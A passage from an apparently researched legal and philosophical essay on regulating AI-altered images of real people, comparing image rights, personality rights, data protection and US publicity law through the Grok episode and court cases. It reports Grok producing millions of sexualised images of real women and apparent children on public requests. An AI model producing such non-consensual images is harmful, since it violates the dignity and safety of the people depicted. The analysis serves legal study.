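# Likeness Rights, Contextual Integrity and Defamation as Grounds for Regulating AI-Altered Images of People

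## How photographs of real people are altered, and what happened with Grok

Generative alteration is the use of a generative AI model to change an image of a real person or to make a new image from it. Such a model is trained on very large numbers of existing pictures, sounds or texts and produces new ones. The person in the picture usually has no part in the alteration. A user can copy a photograph that a stranger posted online, type a sentence describing a change, and get a version in which the stranger wears different clothes or none, stands somewhere else, or appears to recommend a product.

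People retouched photographs long before computers existed, and courts have dealt with unwanted pictures for well over a century, so much existing law might apply to AI-altered images. But lawyers and philosophers disagree about what makes such images wrong. The answer determines which images are unlawful and what the companies that build image models have to do about them.

### How a model edits a photograph

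Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures until nothing recognisable remains. The model learns to predict that noise, using each picture's caption as a guide, so that software can subtract it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise the model predicts, while the user's text steers the result.

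Editing works the same way, except that an existing photograph constrains the result. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) describes a technique called inpainting, in which the software masks one region of a photograph and the model fills it with content that fits both the text and the surrounding pixels. Newer editors need no mask. The user supplies a photograph and an instruction, and the model regenerates the picture while keeping most of it close to the original.

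A model that "undresses" someone has no information about the body under the clothes. It generates a statistically plausible body based on the pose and build in the photograph and the pictures in its training data. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its maker had trained it only on images of women. The resulting image combines the person's real face with an invented body, so laws that protect only true private facts, or punish only falsehoods that people would believe, are hard to apply to it.

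Face-swapping, the older technique, required more of its users. It puts one person's face onto another person's body in existing pictures or footage. In December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of fake nude images of famous women with a face-swap model (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). Users could work only with the pictures or footage available, the body belonged to a real performer, and good results took technical skill.

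A third method adapts a model to one person. Someone takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and trains it further on photographs of that person until it can depict them in any scene on request. Users can then share the adapted model as a file. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 such "deepfake" variants, most of them sexual, on sites where developers share models. When one of these sites, Civitai, banned models of real people in April 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them again elsewhere.

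An image model needs only one photograph of a person to edit their image on request, without video footage or further training. The user supplies the photograph with the request, and the model need not retain anything about the person afterwards. A developer therefore cannot protect people simply by keeping their pictures out of the training data.

### What counts as a likeness

Here, a likeness means the set of features by which others recognise a person, chiefly face, body and voice. Bariach and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a visual depiction that identifies a person well enough to leave viewers unsure whether it represents that person. They exclude the voice, following a US appeals court's reading of the term in *Midler v. Ford*. Their definition suits a study of image models but is poorly suited to faked video advertisements, where a cloned voice may matter as much as the face.

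Both definitions depend on whether other people recognize the person, not on any particular trait. In *Brophy v. Almanzar*, a man complained that the cover art of an album by the rapper Cardi B showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was not visible. The court left the jury to decide whether viewers could identify him. A face is usually enough to identify someone but is not always necessary, so cropping the head out of an altered photograph does not settle whether the person is identifiable.

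### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Since December 2024 it has also operated inside the social network X, where users can call on it by name in a public conversation and it replies in the same thread. Previously, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), someone who wanted a fake nude of a real person had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and then distribute it somewhere else. On X the photograph was already there, and generating the image also published it.

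In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let users edit images on X with one click. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a report by the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, dates the surge in use to 29 December. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, the New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date it to 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. By their count, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting with it.

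Many of the requests were short and public. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical wording. Some users asked for bikinis with swastikas on them, and Futurism lists a Holocaust survivor among the women they targeted. Another user had Grok turn a child's "before-school selfie" into a bikini picture. One woman responded to a sexualised image of herself by demanding that it be deleted, saying "I didn't give you my permission".

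The widely quoted estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. Using an AI classifier, they judged 12,995 of them (65%) to be sexualised, photorealistic images of people. After manually checking the subjects' ages, they found 101 that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 of the images Grok produced, which gives estimated totals of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 of children.

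The estimate of 3 million is statistically solid, but the estimate of 23,000 rests on 101 images, and chance alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition is a bigger limitation than the sampling error. The researchers counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and they did not collect the prompts or the source photographs. They say they cannot tell how many images lacked consent, how many started from a picture that was already sexualised, or how many showed a person who does not exist. The 3 million is therefore a count of sexualised output and only an upper bound on the abuse of real people in that period. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and a broad research category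 as a legal one.

Other counts from the same weeks vary with what the researchers were looking for:

- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Four in five of those people presented as women.
- Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and arrived at a deliberately cautious 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women.
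- Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, put the sexualised share at 85%, according to TechSpot.

Even the lowest of these figures is a very large number of images, and I see no reason to doubt the basic claim of mass misuse.

Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring abuse in the strict sense, though for a later and quieter period. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected about 2 million public Grok conversations and examined the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image. In about 3% of these, a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok supplied it. This figure is not comparable with the 65%, because the definition is much narrower and X had restricted the feature in the meantime. Among these cases, nearly 81% of the targets were feminine-presenting, 86% of the conversations concerned a single person, and 23% of the targets were private individuals,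 almost as many as were celebrities. Requests to remove clothing outright were less common than requests to make an outfit more revealing.

Governments reacted within days. RTTNews reported that Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, but the Philippines lifted its ban on 21 January after xAI agreed to change the tool for that market. California's attorney general began an inquiry, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. When AFP asked xAI for comment, the automated reply was "Legacy Media Lies". X limited image editing to paying users on 8 or 9 January and announced further restrictions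 on 14 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

The official cases have moved slowly since. In October 2026 Ofcom reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In early December the Commission had still not ruled. Meanwhile, people have sued xAI, and Minnesota has banned nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude or sexualised one. An EU ban on such tools took effect in December.

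### Who might answer for an image

In January, X placed responsibility on its users. A spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The user is the obvious person to blame, since no image is made without a request, but three other parties are also involved: the developer that trained the model, the deployer that offers it to the public as a service, and the platform where the image appears and spreads.

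With Grok, one corporate group filled all three of those roles, because xAI trained the model, ran the chatbot and owned X. Elsewhere the roles can be separate. Ding and colleagues point out that operators of nudification apps generally do not say whose model they use, and an image that never leaves the user's phone involves no platform. The distinction matters even within one company. When X put the chatbot's image tool behind a paywall, people could still use the same model for free through Grok's website and app. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act never mentioned Grok. She regards this as a failure to assess a service that was plainly part of the platform or closely related to it.

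### Five test cases

The most notorious examples come from Grok, but they are all sexual and mostly public, so a rule based only on them could easily be too broad or too narrow. Five cases, all involving images altered without the subject's consent, cover a wider range.

- The bikini reply. A woman who is not famous posts a clothed photograph of herself on a public account. A stranger asks a chatbot, in a reply beneath it, to put her in a bikini, and the result appears there. Everyone who sees it knows that it is fake.
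- The private nude. A man uploads a colleague's photograph to a nudification app and keeps the result on his phone. He shows it to nobody and she never finds out.
- The labelled satire. A campaigner publishes a clip in which a serving politician, with a realistic face and voice, sings the praises of a policy that has gone wrong. A caption states throughout that the clip is AI-generated.
- The fake endorsement. An advertisement shows a well-known person recommending an investment that the person has never heard of, with no label. This one is common. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which AI-made images of public figures claim to have profited from such schemes.
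- The friend's edit. Someone replaces the grey sky in a holiday photograph of a friend with sunshine, adds a silly hat, and sends it to their group chat without asking first.

Most people would condemn the first, second and fourth of these and not be bothered by the last, while the satire divides opinion. It is harder to find one principle that explains these reactions, and the possible principles make quite different facts relevant.

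Under a likeness right, a court would ask whether someone used a person's recognisable features without permission. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, not a statute. It is violated when a photograph, or something made from it, is shared in a way that breaks the norms of the setting the photograph came from. In a defamation case, a court would ask whether viewers would take the image as a statement of fact, and whether that statement is false and damages the person's reputation. Under a law against sexual abuse, it would ask whether the image is sexual and whether the person in it agreed.

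## The right to one's own image

Someone who finds an altered photograph of herself online may object simply because it shows her and nobody asked her permission. She need not show that she lost money, that viewers believed the picture or that her reputation suffered. Civil-law countries, where the law rests mainly on comprehensive codes, treat this complaint under the personality right, which protects a person's image, name and dignity because they belong to the person. Two American lawyers arrived at a similar idea in 1890.

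### The camera and the first image rights

At the end of the nineteenth century, George Eastman released the Kodak, the first portable camera. Goodyear (2026), in *Kodak to Deepfakes*, recounts the alarm that followed. Until then, witnesses could only describe what a stranger did in public, but now anyone could photograph it, and newspapers could show the picture to millions.

Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, a future Supreme Court justice, responded in the *Harvard Law Review* with "The Right to Privacy". They wrote that invasions of privacy could cause "mental pain and distress" worse than a bodily injury. Courts already stopped people from publishing someone else's private letters, regardless of their value. Warren and Brandeis argued that those rulings rested on the principle of an "inviolate personality" rather than on property. They concluded that a publisher could not escape liability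 by showing that the material was true or that he had meant no malice.

They also thought the right ended once a person had published the facts herself. That limit is a problem for the woman in the bikini reply because she posted the photograph herself, although it showed her clothed. American law later turned much of the idea into the right of publicity, which mainly protects the commercial value of an identity. Goodyear wants courts to restore the earlier concern for dignity, partly because protecting commercial value does little for people who are not famous.

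In 1898 two photographers got into the room where the former German chancellor Otto von Bismarck lay dead and took his picture. Germany recognised no right to one's own image, so the country's highest court had to rely on the photographers' trespass when it ordered the pictures destroyed. Germany then protected the right more directly in a 1907 statute on copyright in fine art and photography, the *Gesetz betreffend das Urheberrecht an Werken der bildenden Künste und der Photographie* (KUG).

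Section 22 of the KUG is still in force. It permits people to distribute a portrait or display it publicly "only with the consent of the person depicted". If the person accepted payment for sitting, the law presumes consent in cases of doubt. For ten years after a death, the relatives decide. Section 23 lists the exceptions:

- portraits from the sphere of contemporary history;
- pictures in which people are incidental to a landscape or other place;
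- pictures of assemblies, processions and similar events;
- portraits that nobody commissioned, if showing them serves a higher interest of art.

Even then, publication must not harm a legitimate interest of the person depicted. According to Lexmea's *Kunsturhebergesetz*, an online edition of the act, section 33 makes a breach punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine, but the authorities prosecute only on application.

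The consent rule in section 22 protects everyone, famous or not, and requires no proof of loss or falsehood. But it covers only distribution and public display, so it does not apply to a man who makes a nude image of his colleague and keeps it on his phone.

### The Authority Interest View

An image right must cover making a picture as well as publishing it if it is to condemn a nude fake that is kept private. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, the Oxford philosopher Kirkpatrick (2026) argues for such a right. He starts from Carl Öhman's thought experiment about a sexual fake that only its maker can ever see. Kirkpatrick thinks most people would still call it wrong, and that accounts based on harm cannot explain why, since the fake changes nothing in the victim's life.

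Philosophers call such an act a bare wronging. One example is trespassing on someone's land without damaging anything. Another is secretly photographing a friend after promising not to. Kirkpatrick explains these cases with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher David Owens. Some interests, such as the interest in being liked, exist whether or not anyone has a duty to respect them. Others are interests in having a say over what people may do. A landowner's interest in deciding who may enter matters for its own sake, even when an intruder would do no damage.

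The Authority Interest View applies this to images. People have an interest in "having authority over who does what with their image", which grounds a specific right against what Kirkpatrick calls algorithmic conscription, the use of someone's face or voice as raw material to generate acts the person never performed. He bases this on an interest in authorship, meaning that the acts and performances credited to a person should have come only from that person.

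A second example shows how this view differs from accounts based on falsehood or privacy. Someone hires a body double to re-enact a pornographic actor's widely available scene frame by frame, then puts the actor's face on the double. The result reveals nothing private and shows only what the actor really did. Kirkpatrick thinks the actor is still wronged, and compares the case to a forged cheque. If A owes B £50 and B forges A's signature on a cheque for £50, the amount is right, but B has taken a decision that was A's to make.

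On this view, posting a photograph does not license every use of it. Altering someone's image without consent remains wrong even with a label or watermark, because these address deception rather than the lack of permission. The view permits uses the person has agreed to, such as a synthetic voice for a patient who can no longer speak or a film star made to look younger on screen.

Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will see a private fake as just a sexual fantasy aided by technology. He calls this an "intuition stalemate" and says his explanation of the wrong is for people who already believe there is one. The concession is significant because harm-based accounts handle private fakes worst.

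### Depiction and simulation

A right over every use of one's image would forbid too much. Kirkpatrick considers four uses that seem innocent. A customer shows a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger whose haircut they want. A hobbyist paints a celebrity in oils from a public photograph. An animator draws a crude caricature of a politician. Someone looks at a yearbook photograph and has a sexual fantasy about the person in it.

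Kirkpatrick argues that the customer, the painter and the animator depict their subjects or refer to them. A painter interprets what she sees and produces the picture through her own skill, and the result is not presented as something the subject did. A generative model processes the subject's features as data and manufactures a performance from them, which Kirkpatrick calls simulation. The fantasy is permissible for a different reason. It is a private mental event, which shared rules do not govern, whereas a fake on a phone exists outside its maker's mind.

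This distinction combines a test of how a picture was made with a test of what it presents, and the two can give opposite answers. Suppose a retoucher spends a week putting a colleague's face on a nude body by hand. No model processed her features and the picture is entirely the retoucher's work, yet the colleague's complaint seems just as strong as if an app had made it in seconds. Conversely, if a user asks a generative model for a crude cartoon of a politician, the model processes the politician's features, but the output may look exactly like the animator's drawing that Kirkpatrick allows.

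If the right depends on how a picture was made, the AI cartoon violates it and the retoucher's picture does not. The results are more plausible if it depends on how the picture is presented, but then the word "algorithmic" is unnecessary. Kirkpatrick has reason to accept this second reading, since he applies his general view to upskirting and "revenge pornography", which don't require AI. The right would then protect people against realistic pictures that show them doing things they did not do.

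This version also has difficulty with known fakes. Kirkpatrick grounds the right in an interest in being the origin of acts that others attribute to us, but viewers of a clearly labelled clip do not attribute the act to the politician. He answers that a forged signature on a cheque wrongs the account holder even if the bank spots it. But the forger is trying to use the account holder's power to authorise a payment, whereas a labelled clip authorises nothing. The analogy fits fake endorsements, in which an advertiser usurps a person's power to vouch for something, much better than labelled satire. On this view as it stands, a realistic satirical clip is wrong whatever its caption, but the same joke is permissible as a drawing.

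### The Ron Sommer decision

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2005) also distinguished photographs from caricatures, but based the distinction on what viewers would believe. In 2000 a magazine illustrated an article about Deutsche Telekom's difficulties with a montage of the company's chairman, Ron Sommer, sitting on a large, crumbling magenta "T", with his head on another man's body. The publisher admitted stretching the head by about 5%. Sommer complained that the alterations made his face longer, his cheeks and chin fleshier and his skin paler.

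Two lower courts granted Sommer an injunction. The Federal Court of Justice reversed them, reasoning that readers would recognise the whole picture as a montage and would not expect any part of it to be realistic. The Constitutional Court disagreed. Readers could tell that Sommer had not sat on a giant letter, but they had no indication that his face had been altered, and people assume that a photograph shows what its subject looks like. The picture was therefore a false factual statement about his appearance. Freedom of opinion does not protect such false information, even in satire, if readers cannot detect the manipulation.

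In the full decision (BVerfG 2005), the judges held that a manipulation affects the right of personality whether its maker meant well or ill, and whether viewers think it improves or spoils the person's looks. But they also held that nobody has a right to be seen "only as he would like to see himself". They sent the case back partly because no court had settled whether the changes were too trivial to matter, for example because only a very attentive comparison with the original would reveal them.

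The judges did not require proof of financial loss or damaged reputation, which fits the authority view. But their reasoning depends on the manipulation being covert, so it is less useful against the bikini reply, which everyone in the thread knows is fake. The woman's lawyer would have a stronger case under the consent rule in section 22, arguing that the altered picture is still her portrait.

### Article 1019 and the face-swap cases in China

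China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, covers both forged and unauthorised images of people. A case summary from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, includes an English text of the two main articles. Article 1018 gives every natural person a right to their likeness, defined as an external image in video, sculpture, drawing or another medium "by which the person can be identified". Article 1019 prohibits infringing that right "by means of vilification, defamation, or forgery by using information technology". It also bars anyone from acting to "produce, use, or publicly disclose" a person's portrait without consent, unless the law provides otherwise.

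China's earlier civil statute prohibited using a person's portrait only when the use was for profit, a condition the Civil Code dropped. The code's ban covers making a portrait as well as disclosing it, so its wording applies to a nude image that is made and kept private. It also covers drawings, so Kirkpatrick's oil painter has no general exemption and must rely on article 1020, which allows limited use of already public portraits for purposes such as personal study and art appreciation.

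In a Chongqing case from 2023, a company put a man's portrait in its face-swapping app without asking him, so that paying members could generate pictures and videos with his face. The court found that the company had infringed his portrait right. It ordered an apology and 3,000 yuan in compensation, although he had asked for more than 50,000.

The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result on the portrait claim in two judgments of 20 June 2024. According to China Daily, the plaintiffs were two women popular for videos in the style of ancient China. An app company had taken their videos, replaced their faces with others and offered the results to paying members as face-swap templates.

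The Beijing Internet Court's summary of the case in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight model AI cases, confirms that the portrait claim failed. The court asked whether viewers could identify the plaintiff. It held that a likeness centres on the face but may also include a distinctive body part, a voice or a highly recognisable movement. It found that the templates kept only the makeup, hairstyle, costume, lighting and camera cuts, all of which can be separated from a particular person, and that viewers would take the person on screen to be someone else. It also found that the company had not vilified, defaced or forged her portrait.

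Her claim over personal information succeeded. To make the template, the company had collected a video containing her face without her consent and used software to blend her features and expressions with those of another face. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that the videos carried a notice refusing a licence to paid software. A contractor had supplied the face-swapping technology, but the company was still responsible because it had decided how to process the information. The court ordered a written apology and compensation, which China Daily put at 3,500 yuan, or about $482. Neither side appealed.

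This ruling separates two ideas that Kirkpatrick combines. The company used the women's features as raw material, which he would call conscription, but the templates attributed no performance to the women because viewers could not recognise them. The judges applied data protection law to the use of the features and reserved the portrait right for pictures in which others can recognise the person. In *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ruan (2026) criticises courts for weighing all the circumstances to decide whether a portrait is recognisable, since this gives judges too much discretion. Ruan proposes a standard that varies with whether the interest at stake is dignity, identity or property.

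The same court has also protected people's voices where the public could recognise the plaintiff. In a case similar to the fake endorsement, a promoter sold parenting books by combining footage of a well-known educator's lectures with an AI imitation of the educator's voice. The court found that this unauthorised use infringed the educator's portrait and voice rights, and it held the bookseller jointly liable. In another case, a media company that owned the copyright in a voice actor's recordings let a software firm build a text-to-speech product from them. The court held that copyright in a recording does not include the power to license an AI copy of the speaker's voice.

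The Beijing Internet Court also ruled for a public figure whom users of a bookkeeping app had turned into an "AI companion". According to Davidson and Ng (2026) in *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI-related Cases*, the court found infringements of the plaintiff's name and image rights. It also found an infringement of general personality rights, because users could have seemingly real interactions with a character closely tied to a real person.

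### Indian orders and people who are not famous

India has no statute comparable to the KUG or article 1019. Its courts have developed personality rights case by case, and the best-known orders protect entertainers. The Delhi High Court restrained AI misuse of the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice in 2023, and the Bombay High Court granted similar protection to the singer Arijit Singh in 2024.

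On 8 July 2026, the Bombay High Court granted the actor Preity Zinta an interim order that requires platforms to remove fakes of her. She had found AI-generated videos, morphed images and chatbots that used her identity, and her counsel told the court that nearly 275 websites hosted such material. Bar & Bench's *Preity Zinta gets Bombay High Court nod to sue Google, Meta* (2026) lists memes among the things she complained of, so her claim overlaps with ordinary online humour. *'Case Made Out For Protective Relief'* (Mahajani, 2026) reports that, at an earlier hearing, the court had asked the parties to devise a takedown procedure that would also protect lawful content. Bar & Bench's *Relief to Preity Zinta as Bombay High Court orders takedown* (2026) reports that the court refused to let platforms claim to be passive conduits. A full trial could still narrow the order.

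It is uncertain whether such orders would help someone who is not famous. The Pioneer's *Bombay HC orders removal of Priety Zinta deepfakes* (2026) reports that Justice Madhav Jamdar based personality, publicity and moral rights on Articles 19 and 21 of India's constitution. Article 19 protects free expression, Article 21 protects life and liberty, including the right to live with dignity, and neither depends on fame. The Supreme Court also said in *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994) that using a person's name or likeness without consent, in advertising or otherwise, can violate privacy.

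But Justice Jamdar also noted that Zinta had built a valuable public identity over a film career of more than 25 years. The woman in the bikini reply has no such asset. The constitutional argument covers her, but she would have to persuade a judge to apply it without the commercial reasoning. She would also have to pay for a lawsuit and track down the copies herself.

### The friend's edit

All these rules risk covering too much, as the edited photograph of the friend shows. Article 1019, read literally, forbids adding the sunny sky and the silly hat, because the sender produced and used a portrait without consent. If sending the result to a group chat counts as distribution, Section 22 of the KUG may forbid it, and would then forbid sending the unedited photograph too. The Sommer decision rules out the defence that the sender meant well. The edit also seems wrong on Kirkpatrick's view, since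 a model has processed the friend's features to show her wearing something she never wore.

One reply is that the friend has tacitly consented, since people who share holiday pictures with one another generally accept jokes of this kind. This is probably right for most friends, but it shifts the argument from the right itself to what members of that group can expect of one another. A stranger who adds the same hat and posts the result publicly cannot rely on tacit consent.

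A defender of image rights could also narrow their scope. The new sky does not change how the friend looks or what she appears to be doing, so it does not affect her interest in authorship. The added hat affects it slightly, but the German judges accepted that some alterations may be too trivial to harm anyone's personality, and an obviously added hat deceives nobody.

Kirkpatrick's comparison with trespass suggests another answer, which is that the edit is a wrong but a tiny one. A person who cuts across a neighbour's lawn wrongs the neighbour a little, and sensible neighbours do not sue. An overbroad right can be tolerable when it is enforced through private lawsuits, because the friend decides whether to complain. It works less well as a basis for regulating image tools, because a company that has to block unauthorised edits in advance cannot wait to find out whether the friend minds.

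*Cheng v. Sun*, another of the Beijing model cases, began in a similar setting. Cheng and Sun belonged to the same WeChat group for photographers. Sun used AI to turn Cheng's profile picture into an anime-style image with an exposed chest and posted it to the group. Members recognised Cheng from the face shape, the pose and the surrounding conversation and, according to Davidson and Ng, made vulgar comments. Cheng repeatedly told Sun to stop, but Sun sent Cheng more pictures privately, some showing wooden legs or three arms. The court held that the group post infringed Cheng's rights in image and reputation. Because Sun had sent the later pictures only to Cheng, the court treated them as a violation of dignity under the general personality right.

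Sun, like the friend, ran a group member's photograph through a generative model without asking, and the results were cartoons that nobody could mistake for photographs. But Sun's pictures were sexual and degrading, and Cheng had objected. The authority view explains well why the objection matters, since someone who keeps sending hat pictures after being asked to stop does wrong for that reason alone. It explains less well why the sexual content matters. Kirkpatrick treats humiliation and similar harms as secondary wrongs, which are no less serious but result from the loss of authority. On that account, Sun's first picture and the silly hat involve the same primary wrong and differ only in what followed, which few people in Cheng's position would accept.

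## Likeness as property that can be licensed

The landowner in Kirkpatrick's comparison can keep trespassers out, but she can also rent the field to a farmer, sell it or leave it to her children. Some American laws and bills treat a person's face and voice in much the same way, so people can sell permission to use them as well as refuse it.

### The case for ownership

Ownership is attractive mainly because the owner has to prove so little. Someone who sues for defamation must show that a statement was false and hurt her reputation, and someone who sues for emotional harm must show how badly she suffered. An owner only has to show that the thing is hers and that the defendant used it without permission. The woman in the bikini reply could win by showing that the picture depicts her and that she did not agree to it, even though everyone in the thread knew it was fake.

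Ownership also suits the platforms that have to act on complaints. A moderator cannot easily judge how humiliating a picture is, but can often tell whether it shows the person complaining. American copyright law has worked this way since 1998. A platform can avoid liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material when the owner sends a notice.

Some people also want to license their likeness for a fee. An actor may agree to be made to look younger on screen, and a narrator may sell a synthetic version of her voice. When ownership is clear, buyers know whom to ask, and performers have something to sell because they can exclude everyone else.

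The injury is also hard to price because most people's faces have no market value. Courts that have to estimate the harm often award little, as in the Chongqing face-swap case. A statute can instead set a minimum sum for each violation, as copyright statutes often do.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American lawyers a further reason to treat likeness as property. It protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Goodyear argues in *Dignity and Deepfakes* that the claims best suited to the harm, such as defamation and infliction of emotional distress, cannot stop an image from spreading because section 230 blocks them. Copyright and trademark claims escape section 230 but have little to do with a victim's dignity. He thinks the right of publicity could fill the gap if courts classify it as intellectual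 property, which they disagree about. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in 2007 that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law, which excludes rights created by states. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* in 2021 that the exception covers state intellectual property law too.

### The right of publicity and the Reface app

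The right of publicity got its name in 1953, when a federal appeals court decided a dispute between two chewing-gum companies over pictures of baseball players. The court held that a player could grant one company the exclusive use of his photograph, and that the company could enforce the grant against a rival. The Supreme Court has decided only one case on the right, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), in which a television station had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act. Goodyear regards the decision as a turning point, after which courts increasingly described the right as intellectual property and tied it to economic interests.

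Protection varies by state, and some states offer little or none. In California, a plaintiff suing under judge-made law must show that the defendant used her identity without her consent, gained some advantage from it and injured her. Section 3344 of the state's Civil Code creates a separate claim against anyone who, without consent, knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on or in products, or to advertise or sell something. The plaintiff can recover the defendant's profits from the use, plus her actual losses or $750, whichever is greater. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, a serious risk for a plaintiff without money.

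*Young v. NeoCortext* shows how broadly the commercial requirement can apply. NeoCortext ran Reface, an app that let users put their own faces onto people in pictures and video clips. Its searchable catalogue included the image of Kyland Young, a former contestant on the American reality show *Big Brother*. The free version of the app put a watermark on its results, which paying subscribers could remove. Young argued that the free swaps advertised the subscription, so NeoCortext was using his likeness to sell a product.

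In September 2023 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case. NeoCortext argued that copyright law displaced the claim because the catalogue consisted of other people's copyrighted footage. The judge disagreed because Young was complaining about the use of his identity to sell the app, not the copying of footage. NeoCortext also relied on a free-speech defence for works that transform a likeness into something new. The judge did not accept this defence at that stage because the swap changed only the face and left Young's body in the setting that had made him known. The ruling did not decide whether NeoCortext was liable.

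Young had an easier case than the two women in the Beijing template cases, because the catalogue itself displayed him. He also had an easier case than the woman in the bikini reply, because NeoCortext had stocked the catalogue and used the results to sell subscriptions. A stranger chose her photograph, and he was selling nothing. She might argue that X used such pictures to attract subscribers after it restricted image editing to paying users, but nobody at the company selected her picture for that purpose. Goodyear accepts that a right limited to commerce would stop fake advertisements but not sexualised fakes.

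### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

In 2024, Tennessee dropped much of the commercial requirement from its 1984 publicity law by passing the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. The name reflects the importance of the state's music industry.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It also covers imitations of a voice if listeners can readily identify the person. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person has not authorised it, is liable even if they aren't advertising anything. The act also creates liability for distributing software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. It exempts news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

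A successful plaintiff can obtain an injunction and recover actual damages and the defendant's profits. These remedies work well for a singer who loses sales to a cloned voice, but they do less for a harassment victim who lost no money and whose harasser made none, because the act has no general minimum award.

Tennessee's law treats the right more like an ordinary asset than most of these laws do. A living person can assign the right as well as license it. It continues for ten years after death and then for as long as the owner keeps using it commercially. A record company with an exclusive contract can also sue on the artist's behalf.

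### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has been considering a national likeness right since 2023. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts the bill introduced on 20 May 2026 as the fourth version, after a discussion draft and two bills that did not pass. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the new bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June (Donaldson, 2026). The committee's amended text went onto the Senate's calendar on 24 June, and in late August that was still the last action listed by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Both houses would have to pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, or its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

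The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as amended, gives every individual a right to authorise the use of digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica must be computer-generated, "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as that person. It must also either show something the person did not do or materially alter "the fundamental character" of a real performance or appearance. An edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini probably meets this test, but replacing a grey sky does not, and a drawn caricature is not realistic enough. The definition therefore avoids the problem that the friend's edit poses for China's Article 1019.

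The right is property, but a living owner can only license it, not assign it, and creditors cannot take it in bankruptcy. A licence can last at most ten years and must be written, signed and reasonably specific about the intended uses. For someone under 18, the limit is five years, a court must approve the terms, and the licence ends at adulthood. Collective bargaining agreements that cover digital replicas can set other rules. After the owner's death, the right passes to heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time while they keep using the likeness publicly, up to a limit of 70 years.

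Displaying, distributing or transmitting a replica to the public without authorisation violates the right, but making one and keeping it does not. Liability also requires that the defendant know the use is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. A platform that hosts user uploads acquires this knowledge through a formal notice, which must identify the person and the material and include a good-faith statement that no exception applies.

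The platform must then remove the item as soon as is technically and practically feasible. It must also remove later uploads that match the item's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. A new edit of the same photograph would have a different fingerprint, so the victim would have to send another notice.

*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents the bill's new counter-notice procedure as a protection for free speech. The uploader has to sign in person before a notary, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. After at least 14 days, the platform may restore the material unless the person depicted has sued. The notary requirement is likely to deter anonymous harassers, but also teenagers who post harmless parodies.

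The minimum damages depend on who violated the right:

- An individual owes $5,000 for each work that contains the replica.
- A company that is not an online service owes $25,000 for each work.
- An online service that has tried in good faith to follow the notice rules also owes $25,000 for each work.
- An online service that has not tried owes $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 for each work. It reaches that ceiling after 150 displays.

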